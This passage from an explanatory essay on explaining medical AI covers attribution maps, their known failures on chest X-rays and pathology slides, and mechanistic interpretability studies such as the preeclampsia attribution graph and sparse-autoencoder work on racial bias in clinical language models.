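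For the small network, blanking an input can mean setting it to zero. The original input gives an output of 0.9. Without b the output is 0.3, without a it is −0.4, and without either it is 0. LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original. If each blanked input halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting formula gives a score of 0.97 to a and 0.27 to b. Changing the software setting so that all four copies count equally changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.1, even though the network is the same.

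### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its members. The idea is to add the inputs one at a time, note how much the output changes when each arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. The score for input i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

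- n is the number of inputs.
- S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, and the sum runs over every such set. |S| is the number of inputs in it.
- v(S) is the network's output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest have baseline values.
- The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S arrive before i.

Two inputs can be added in two orders, and each order counts for half. At the baseline of (0, 0), the output is 0. If a is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 0.3. If a is added after b, it raises the output from −0.4 to 0.9, a change of 1.3. The average change for a is 0.8. For b, the change is −0.4 when it is added first and 0.6 when it is added second, so the average is 0.1.

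With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the output starts at 0.75. Moving a from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.3 and moving b from 0.5 to 0.4 subtracts 0.15, whichever moves first, so the scores are 0.3 for a and −0.15 for b.

| Method for the patient with a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| LIME, weight halved for each blanked input | 0.97 | 0.27 |
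| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 | −0.15 |

Every row is correct. The sign for b changes between the last two rows because the comparison changes. Compared with someone who has zero on both measurements, this patient's b adds a little to the output. Compared with someone who has 0.5 on both, this patient's b is low, which lowers the output by 0.15. A doctor who reads only "b: −0.15" can't tell what it means without knowing who the patient is being compared with.

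Studies make this choice differently. Chapagai and colleagues compared each chest X-ray with 50 random X-rays from the hospital that supplied their training data, so their scores show how an image differs from a typical one. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) compared patches of lymph node with 200 patches labelled as free of cancer, so its scores show how a patch differs from a healthy one. Both studies had to estimate the scores, because an exact calculation for an image divided into just 100 regions would have to consider about 10³⁰ sets of regions.

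### What a score implies about changing an input

The sign of an input's score may not match the effect of raising that input, though people often assume that a positive score means raising the input would raise the output. In the small network, slightly raising b raises the output for the earlier patient with a = 0.2 and b = 0.9. But with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are 0.325 for a and −0.575 for b. The score for b is negative because of how the output changes as b increases from zero, far from this patient's values.

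Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

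Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a model has one kind of behaviour near a patient, such as rising with b, or another kind, such as falling. Any rule for deciding this from the score has a specificity (how often it recognises models of the first kind, in the worst case) and a sensitivity (how often it recognises models of the second kind, again in the worst case). The theorem is:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

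A rule's worst-case success rates for the two kinds of model add up to at most 100%. If a rule is right at least 70% of the time about every model of one kind, its worst-case success rate for the other kind is at most 30%. Flipping a coin without looking at the model gets 50% for both, which already reaches this limit.

An example with one input, x, shows why. The baseline is x = 0, and the patient has x = 0.5. In model A, the output always equals x. In model B, the output rises from 0 to 0.7 as x goes from 0 to 0.3, then falls steadily to 0.5 at x = 0.5. Both outputs are 0.5 higher for the patient than at the baseline, so any complete method must give x a score of 0.5 in both models. But raising the patient's x slightly would raise the output of A and lower the output of B. The proof uses much the same approach for models with many inputs, keeping the model's behaviour near the patient fixed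 and changing it further away to give the score any desired value.

The theorem requires a model type that can bend like this, as ordinary neural networks can. It also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often the scores mislead in practice. To measure that, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores could be used to predict if raising or lowering an input, within 10% of its range, would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple data tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

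The image result may matter less to a hospital than it seems, because the test treated single pixels as inputs and radiologists care about regions. The theorem also doesn't make Shapley values wrong for their intended purpose, which is to divide the output's difference from a baseline among the inputs. To find out how changing the input affects the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and rerunning the model each time.

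### Maps of networks with random weights

A map could look sensible and have almost nothing to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working backward, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

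Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers were random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many of the network's layers, a bird in one photograph was still visible in the map, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had stopped correlating with the original map almost as soon as randomisation began. This is probably because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so shapes in the image remain visible. A radiologist who judged such a map by eye could mistake the anatomy in the X-ray for something the network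 had learned.

Chapagai and colleagues repeated the weight test on their two chest X-ray networks, and Grad-CAM passed. After they reset the final layer, the average correlation between old and new maps was 0.03 for one network and −0.13 for the other. Passing shows that a map depends on the trained weights, which is close to the minimum requirement for an attribution map.

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays instead of the model's weights, making changes that experts found hard to spot. These changes lowered a commercial prototype's AUROC by 8.6% but left its heat map the same, so the map did not show that the prototype was doing worse. The AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

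### Finding the abnormality

Radiologists can also check whether a map points at the disease. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on two large public image datasets. They checked whether the maps located abnormalities, changed when the network's weights were randomized, and stayed similar across retrained copies of the same network and across networks of different designs. Every method failed at least one of these tests. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who needs to locate abnormalities train a network for that task. This is sensible advice, and it weakens the case for putting a heat map on a classifier.

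In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues published a larger comparison, which covered seven methods and ten conditions on chest X-rays, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Two radiologists outlined each abnormality, and three others independently marked the same images as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best, but the point it highlighted most strongly fell inside the outline about 29% less often than the point the benchmark radiologists chose, and about 66% less often for lung lesions. It did worst on small and irregular abnormalities.

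Radiologists have still outperformed attribution maps in later tests. Chapagai and colleagues used the same benchmark on 520 findings. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% of them with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. Radiologists scored 88.8%. Grad-CAM's results varied widely between conditions. With the convolutional network, it located 96% of enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training images, but only 5% of cases of pleural thickening at two hospitals in Hanoi.

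Three-dimensional scans may be harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. Although the paper promotes a rival method and this was one radiologist's judgement, the result is hard to interpret favourably.

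In all these tests, when a map misses the lesion, the map may misrepresent the network, or the network may have responded to something else. In the study by Saporta and colleagues, the classifier was nearly perfect at detecting devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's peak landed on the device only about 36% of the time. The classifier may have relied on other signs that a patient had a device, or Grad-CAM's grid may have been too coarse for a thin tube. Measuring agreement with radiologists can't show which explanation is correct, because a faithful map should miss the lesion whenever the network ignores it.

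Costa da Silva's study of pathology images treats the two questions separately, applying versions of LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP to three networks that detect breast cancer in patches of lymph node. The first measure is overlap with pathologists' outlines, which is the area inside both the map and the outline divided by the area inside at least one of them. The second is faithfulness, which is the average fall in the network's estimated probability of cancer as a program covers the highest-scoring pixels step by step with the image's average colour.

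Different methods scored best on the two measures. GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each cell separately, agreed best with the pathologists. Its overlap on the most accurate network was 0.52, against 0.46 for SHAP and 0.38 for ordinary Grad-CAM. SHAP was the most faithful, with an average fall in probability of 0.61, against 0.57 for GradCAM++ and 0.44 for Grad-CAM. A hospital therefore has to choose between the method that agrees best with pathologists and the one that best identifies the pixels the network used.

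The methods also highlight partly different areas of the same patch. Pairs of maps scored between 0.52 and 0.71 for overlap, on a scale from 0 (no shared area) to 1 (identical areas). Costa da Silva takes the higher scores as a sign that the shared regions matter to the network. That may be too optimistic. Two maps that each coloured a random half of the patch would score about 0.5, so the scores are hard to judge without knowing how much of the patch the maps covered. Costa da Silva also reports a correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy and its maps' overlap with the outlines, and suggests that better classifiers produce better explanations, but the 15 data points come from only three networks.

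LIME's procedure can miss evidence that a classifier relies on. In the study, when a patch consisted entirely of tumour, LIME gave low scores everywhere, because blanking out one region left plenty of tumour elsewhere and made little difference to the output. The tumour was presumably still the reason for that output.

Each patch in this dataset is only 96 pixels wide. To analyze a complete slide, a network combines many patches into one result. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that researchers use heat maps of complete slides to look for new signs of disease, but have barely investigated whether the maps are valid.

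### Spotting mistakes at a new hospital

A hospital might not care whether the map outlines a lesion neatly if a strange-looking map was a sign that the output was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether it was. They trained their two networks on X-rays from a US research hospital and made 303,768 decisions with each, at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital, so a warning would have been useful.

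They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the map's total score inside the chest by the share of the image the chest covered. They compared this with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for a flag. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50%. At the original hospital, choosing by map was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

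Adding the map measure to a detector that already used confidence never improved its AUROC by more than 0.011, and for the convolutional network in Hanoi it made the detector worse. At the original hospital, flags with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong. The detector learned to score them that way, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. Much of this reversal probably came from a different mix of diseases and errors, which a hospital can't know in advance.

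The measure is crude, since a map that highlighted the wrong lung would still count as concentrated on the chest. A stricter measure might catch more errors, but it would require knowing where the lesion was, which would make the network unnecessary. Chapagai and colleagues also didn't test the maps with radiologists, who may notice things in a map that a single number doesn't capture. Their explanation for the result is still persuasive. A confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map highlights the chest, as it would for a correct diagnosis.

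### How maps exposed a shortcut

Attribution maps have been more useful for investigating a whole classifier than for checking one patient. The best example comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a network the same way. Its COVID-19 images were 408 X-rays from journal figures and websites, while its other images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, would therefore help the network get the right answer.

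The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues first ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did the network when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

They then made maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, or the shoulders. The style of the letters and the positioning of the patients differed between the sources.

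A map alone can't prove that a network relies on a letter, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million (taking natural logarithms). They fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280. Swapping a thousand random patches of the same size showed that such large shifts were very unlikely to occur by chance. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

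The map suggested where to look, and the swap provided the proof. Testing at a second hospital had already shown that something was wrong, but not what. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at a second hospital may not reveal every shortcut. Networks could also predict a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from new hospitals. If either was correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could use it and still pass the test.

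Some shortcuts probably don't show up on a map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, differed in sharpness and contrast. The researchers found this by training classifiers to detect such differences, without using heat maps. Sharpness is a property of the whole image, so a network that relied on it might produce a map that covers the lungs and looks normal. Shortcuts from positioning and written labels also persist, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) recommends screening for them before training.

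### What the network takes a region to show

The highlighted letters on the X-rays were easy to interpret because they are clearly not a sign of COVID-19, but a highlighted lung is much harder to interpret. If a network flags a collapsed lung and the map highlights the upper left of the chest, the network may have detected the edge of the collapsed lung or the drain already inserted to treat it. Both are in the same place, so the map would look the same. But a network that detects the drain would be likely to miss untreated patients, the ones doctors need it to find.

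Agreement with experts doesn't remove this doubt. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists as they read chest X-rays. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. That is a good result for Grad-CAM, but a network and a radiologist can focus on the same shadow and disagree about whether it is pneumonia, just as two people can.

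If the method and baseline are clear, a map is evidence of which parts of the image an output is sensitive to. It is only weak evidence of whether the diagnosis is right, as the false alarms in Hanoi showed, and location alone can't show whether the network is responding to a lung or a drain. Researchers can learn more by erasing the drain and running the network again, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters, or by looking inside the network for the parts that respond to drains.

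## Explaining a network by intervening on its internal parts

A network that detects collapsed lungs may be relying on the lung itself or on the drain beside it. To find out which, a researcher can look for an internal part that is active only when the image contains a drain, switch that part off, and run the same X-ray again to see whether the diagnosis changes. Looking for such parts and testing what they do is called mechanistic interpretability.

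The philosophical case for this kind of test comes from James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation, which Buijsman also drew on. For Woodward, explaining an outcome means saying which changes to which factors would alter it, and how. The changes have to be interventions, which affect the outcome only through the factor being changed. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm, so the needle's position doesn't explain the weather. The account also covers the flagpole, since sawing a metre off the pole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole's height.

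Neural networks are unusually well suited to explanation by intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe every internal value exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and set any value at any point in the calculation. A biologist who blocks a protein with a drug rarely has that much control, and the drug may have other effects.

### Copying a value from one run to another

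In the small network, the patient with a = 0.3 and b = 0.9 has a score of 0.15 and gets no flag. The patient with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 has a score of 0.9 and does. The node values are h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.6 for the first patient, and h1 = 0.6 and h2 = 0 for the second. To find out which node is responsible for the different results, we can rerun the unflagged patient with one value copied from the flagged patient:

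- With h1 copied, the score is 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.3, and there is still no flag.
- With h2 copied, the score is 1.5 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.75, and the network flags the patient.

So the second node keeps this patient from getting a flag, at least compared with the other patient. This technique is called activation patching, or an interchange intervention (*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, 2025).

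The result depends on which patient the copied values come from. If they come from a patient with a = 1 and b = 0.9 instead, copying either node is enough to trigger the flag. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results also depend on how large a part researchers copy and how they measure the effect. It cites advice to treat the results as evidence that a part contributes under a particular set-up, not as a complete account of the model's algorithm.

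Other methods only observe the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) classifies the whole field by whether methods observe or intervene. A common method of observation is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read some property from a network's internal values. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) combines probing with patching to study how biomedical language models encode groups of drugs. Adding patching is useful because a probe can detect information that the network never uses. If the small network had a third node that copied *a* but had a weight of zero in the score, a probe could read *a* from it perfectly, but changing the node would not change the score.

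### Finding the parts to change

A single node in a large network is usually not a meaningful part on its own, because nodes tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one node becomes active for several seemingly unrelated concepts (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*). The usual hypothesis is that the network has more concepts to represent than nodes, so it represents each concept by a pattern across many nodes.

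Suppose a layer has only two values but must record three possible findings on an X-ray. It records fluid as (1, 0), a tube as (−0.5, 0.87) and a fracture as (−0.5, −0.87). Each finding has its own direction, but the first value changes for all three, so it can't be labeled as any one finding.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover such directions. Engineers train it to rewrite a layer's values as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then to rebuild the original values from that list:

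z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖z‖₁, averaged over the training examples

- x is the list of the layer's values for one input, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.
- z is the list of features. The first line replaces any negative feature with zero.
- W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are the weights and constants that training adjusts.
- ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared errors in the reconstruction.
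- ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the features' values, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises it. This penalty is what keeps most features at zero.

In the example, an autoencoder could use the three directions as its weights. For an X-ray with a tube, multiplying the layer's values by each direction gives about −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves only the tube feature active, and the reconstruction is exact. For an X-ray with both a tube and a fracture, the layer's values add up to (−1, 0). The two correct features are active at only half strength, and the reconstruction is (−0.5, 0). Representing many findings with few values therefore works best when the findings rarely occur together.

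The autoencoder learns its features without labels. After training, people or a language model label a feature by examining the inputs that activate it most strongly.

Researchers have begun to apply this to medical images. *SCALE* (2026) takes the 1,536 values that a pathology network produces for each small tile of a tissue slide and rewrites them as 12,288 features, each of which may correspond to a visible pattern in the tissue. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports that its features captured up to 94.1% of the variation in the original values, and that ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the original performance on later tasks. Testing whether a diagnosis depends on a given feature still requires changing that feature and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

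### A diagnosis inside a language model

The best-known medical example of such a test is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku (released in October 2024). The researchers described to the model a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. They then asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about if the doctor could ask about only one.

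The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, and its second most likely was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that isn't named in the description. The model might have identified the disease internally and then picked one of its signs, or it might have learned that these words often appear near each other in medical text.

To find out, Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding the layer's values. Its 30 million features took the place of the model's ordinary nodes in a "replacement model". They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones, removed the features and connections that mattered little, and grouped similar features by hand. The result is called an attribution graph.

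In the graph, features for the patient's condition activated a group of features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms, including the two in the model's answers. The pregnancy features contributed most to the preeclampsia group, followed by the blood pressure features. A competing group, for bile duct and gallbladder disorders, was also active.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing the preeclampsia features in Claude itself. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms became inactive, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder disorders. This supports the graph more strongly than if the answer had simply got worse, because the new answer fits the other diagnosis in the graph.

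On Woodward's account, the experiment explains why the model's output was "visual disturbances" rather than "decreased appetite". It doesn't show that the model weighed the evidence well. Since pregnancy contributed most, a doctor might want to know what the model would do with a patient who had the same pain and blood pressure but wasn't pregnant, and one vignette isn't enough to show that.

The results for the study's other vignettes were less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model proposed asking about chest pain, a sensible question because it helps distinguish a heart attack or angina from heart failure. But Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis. They write that the model seems to use many rules of thumb at once, some more medically sound than others.

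The researchers gained satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They say that even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. One reason is that the original method didn't explain the model's attention layers, which move information between words. A later paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, explains part of what those layers calculate and confirms some hypotheses that the first study couldn't check.

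In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) conclude that the preeclampsia case justifies only local trust, for this type of diagnosis in this type of patient, because the connections it revealed are about one disease. They contrast it with work by Feucht and colleagues on how the language model Llama-3.1-8B adds. Asked which month comes eight months after June, the model converts the question to 8 + 6, adds the numbers using 28 nodes in one layer, and later converts 14 into February. It uses the same 28 nodes for weekdays, hours and plain arithmetic. Someone who knows this has grounds to expect correct answers to sums that nobody has tested, provided the model keeps using those nodes. No mechanism that general has been found for diagnosis in the vignettes, and there may not be one, since medicine consists of many separate facts about separate diseases.

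### When a simpler description matches the network

The description "the model identifies the disease and then picks one of its symptoms" has three variables (the findings, the diagnosis and the question to ask), while Claude has vastly more. Causal abstraction, a framework from Geiger and colleagues, defines precisely what it means for such a short description to be true of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a formal version of the idea that detailed and coarse descriptions of one network can serve different purposes.

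In simplified form, the condition is:

τ(N(x, i)) = H(x, j)

- N(x, i) is the state of the network after it runs on input x with intervention i.
- H(x, j) is the state that the short description predicts for the same input with intervention j, the counterpart of i.
- τ is a translation from states of the network to values of the description's variables.

For every input and every intervention in some stated range, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the description.

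Lindsey and colleagues provide an example, although they don't present it as a test of causal abstraction. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers Austin. In a short description of this process, the model goes from city to state to capital. Under that description, changing the state to California changes the capital to Sacramento. When the researchers suppressed the network's features for Texas and activated features for California that they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

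The match isn't perfect, because the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so a full description would need a second arrow. The preeclampsia experiment is one partial check of the same kind. Establishing the three-variable description would take many more experiments that swap in different diseases across patients with different findings.

The translation τ poses a more serious difficulty. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that causal abstraction becomes trivial if τ can be any function at all. For example, a layer might store only the patient's findings, before the network has worked out any diagnosis. A sufficiently complex τ could compute the diagnosis from those findings, and the layer would then count as representing preeclampsia. A researcher would set the diagnosis to gallbladder disease by replacing the stored findings with those of a gallbladder patient. If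 later layers select sensible questions, every test succeeds, even though τ computed the diagnosis attributed to that layer.

The obvious reply is to restrict τ, for example by requiring each variable to correspond to a direction in the layer's values, as in a sparse autoencoder. This rules out translations that do the computation the network is supposed to do, so a success with a simple translation is much better evidence than a success with a complicated one. But a network may store a diagnosis in a more complicated way that the restricted test would miss, so a failure is only weak evidence that the network doesn't store it.

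### Race in clinical notes

*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) is a harder test of these methods because it examines whether they can fix a medical problem as well as find one. ("SAE" means sparse autoencoder.) Ahsan and Wallace used hospital discharge summaries to study two open language models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights.

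They first looked for the feature in each model that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Its AUROC was 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race. The feature was active on phrases such as "African American". In the smaller model, it was also active on mentions of cocaine, incarceration and gunshot wounds, and the larger model showed similar associations.

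Next they raised the feature's value while asking each model whether the patient in each of 500 summaries was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising the corresponding feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the reasons the models wrote for their answers mentioned race.

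These effects are alarming, but they probably overstate how much the models ordinarily rely on race. Ahsan and Wallace chose how far to raise the feature based partly on how many "yes" answers resulted. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so raising it may have suggested violence directly. In Woodward's terms, it isn't clear that the intervention changed only race.

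Suppressing the feature worked well in a simple task. When asked to invent a patient who abused cocaine, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. An added instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and setting the feature to zero lowered it to 46%. In the larger model, the share of Black patients in invented cases of uterine fibroids fell from 99% to 84% with the instruction and to 73% with the feature suppressed.

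The intervention worked badly in more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's stated race, and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain medication. In all five tests, the patient's race measurably shifted the models' answers toward "yes" or "no". Setting every race feature the researchers could find to zero (seven in one model and nine in the other) changed the models' overall lean by no more than 2.9%. It had no effect on the racial difference in three tests and reduced it slightly in two. Instructing the models to make no assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four.

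Because the paired cases were otherwise identical, information about race must have reached the answer somehow. The features labelled as race evidently didn't carry most of it, so a hospital couldn't solve the problem just by switching them off. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complicated cases race is spread out and mixed with clinical concepts, and that removing it might also remove useful medical information.

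The study also shows how feature labels can mislead. One feature, labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" in a public catalogue, was active on heart valve replacements in the discharge summaries. Another, labelled as highway development, responded to words such as "bypass", and so to text about blood vessels. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new labels based on clinical text, and these fitted better. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) similarly reports that, outside medicine, features that had seemed poor tools for controlling a model did far better once researchers chose the labels by a different method.

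Williams and colleagues criticise researchers for using "feature" to mean both something inside the network and what it stands for, which philosophers call the vehicle and the content. An intervention acts on the vehicle, so its measured effect is real even if the label is wrong. But the label is a claim about content, so if it is wrong, the explanation "the model recognised a car repair" is false even when suppressing that feature changes the output exactly as predicted.

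### What kind of explanation this is

Before most of this work existed, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argued in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study complex networks the way biologists study organisms. A network's working structure emerges in training, so nobody has a plan of it. Biologists, who also work without a plan, look for patterns, break a system into functional parts, locate the parts and manipulate them. Kästner and Crook contrast this coordinated effort with the usual "divide and conquer" practice of applying a separate explanation tool to each situation.

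One of their examples is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heat map would highlight the paper, but wouldn't explain why CLIP treated a written word as evidence about the object. Researchers who looked inside found nodes that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding lets us predict the same mistake with other objects and labels. The letters on the COVID-19 X-rays are a similar case in medicine, although researchers found that shortcut with maps and image editing alone.

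Kästner and Crook want explanations that cover how a whole system works, and they accept that these will take much more time and labour. Current results are far from that, because an account that succeeds on a quarter of prompts and captures a fraction of the mechanism explains only a small part of the system.

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise their definition of a valid explanation in this field. It has to be:

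- **Model-level:** about the network itself, and not, for instance, about the software that picks a word from the network's probabilities.
- **Ontic:** about real entities within the network.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** a continuous chain of steps from cause to result, not a statistical correlation or a general law.
- **Falsifiable:** able to yield predictions that a test could contradict.

The preeclampsia account does well on the first and last of these. Suppressing the features might have left the answer unchanged, which would have counted against the account. It does less well on the other two. The 30 million features belong to a replacement model, and the attribution graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" for whatever the replacement gets wrong. The chain of causes therefore has gaps, which makes the account a sketch in Machamer, Darden and Craver's sense. Most published mechanisms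 in biology also began as sketches, so the gaps aren't a reason to reject the account.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps, and not just its outputs, match the network's own, layer by layer. A decision tree that imitates a network's answers using a completely different method is therefore not a mechanistic explanation. Explaining networks this way depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, which is that people can understand the algorithms that let a network handle new cases. The addition example supports this conjecture, but the clinical cases haven't yet settled it.

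### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers test whether they have found the circuit behind a behaviour by corrupting everything outside it and checking that performance is maintained, as *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* explains. However, more than one circuit might pass this test. Méloux and colleagues raised this problem in 2025, and later evidence suggests that it is common.

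Queloz and Beckmann report an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026) on GPT-2, an early language model. Chen and colleagues searched for a circuit that could perform a task by itself, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Across twenty searches, they found several circuits with little overlap. Three connections seemed at first to form a common core, but none was indispensable.

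Networks can also contain backups. Suppose GPT-2 has to complete the sentence "John and Mary went to a shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads, which are units within the attention layers, copy the name into the answer. If researchers suppress one of them, heads in later layers copy the name instead. Someone who tested only the suppressed head would see little change and might conclude that it did nothing. Woodward's account can still count that head as a cause, but only if the researcher holds the backup heads fixed while changing it, which requires knowing that they exist.

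Williams and colleagues reply that researchers shouldn't expect one true way to divide up a network. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the correct level. Similarly, changing a sparse autoencoder's settings can split one feature into several finer ones. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and control for a given purpose. Queloz and Beckmann add that language models may actually work through several overlapping mechanisms, and that redundancy can make a model more robust.

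This answers part of the objection. Two circuits that can each do the job may both be real, just as a person has two kidneys, and descriptions at different levels can all be true. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a worse case, in which two research teams proposed contradictory mechanisms for how the same model performs a mathematical task. Having different purposes doesn't make both mechanisms correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that there is a single underlying explanation, and propose comparing rivals by virtues such as simplicity and success on new data. When researchers can intervene on every value in a network, they can often test the two accounts more directly by looking for an intervention where the accounts imply different results and running it.

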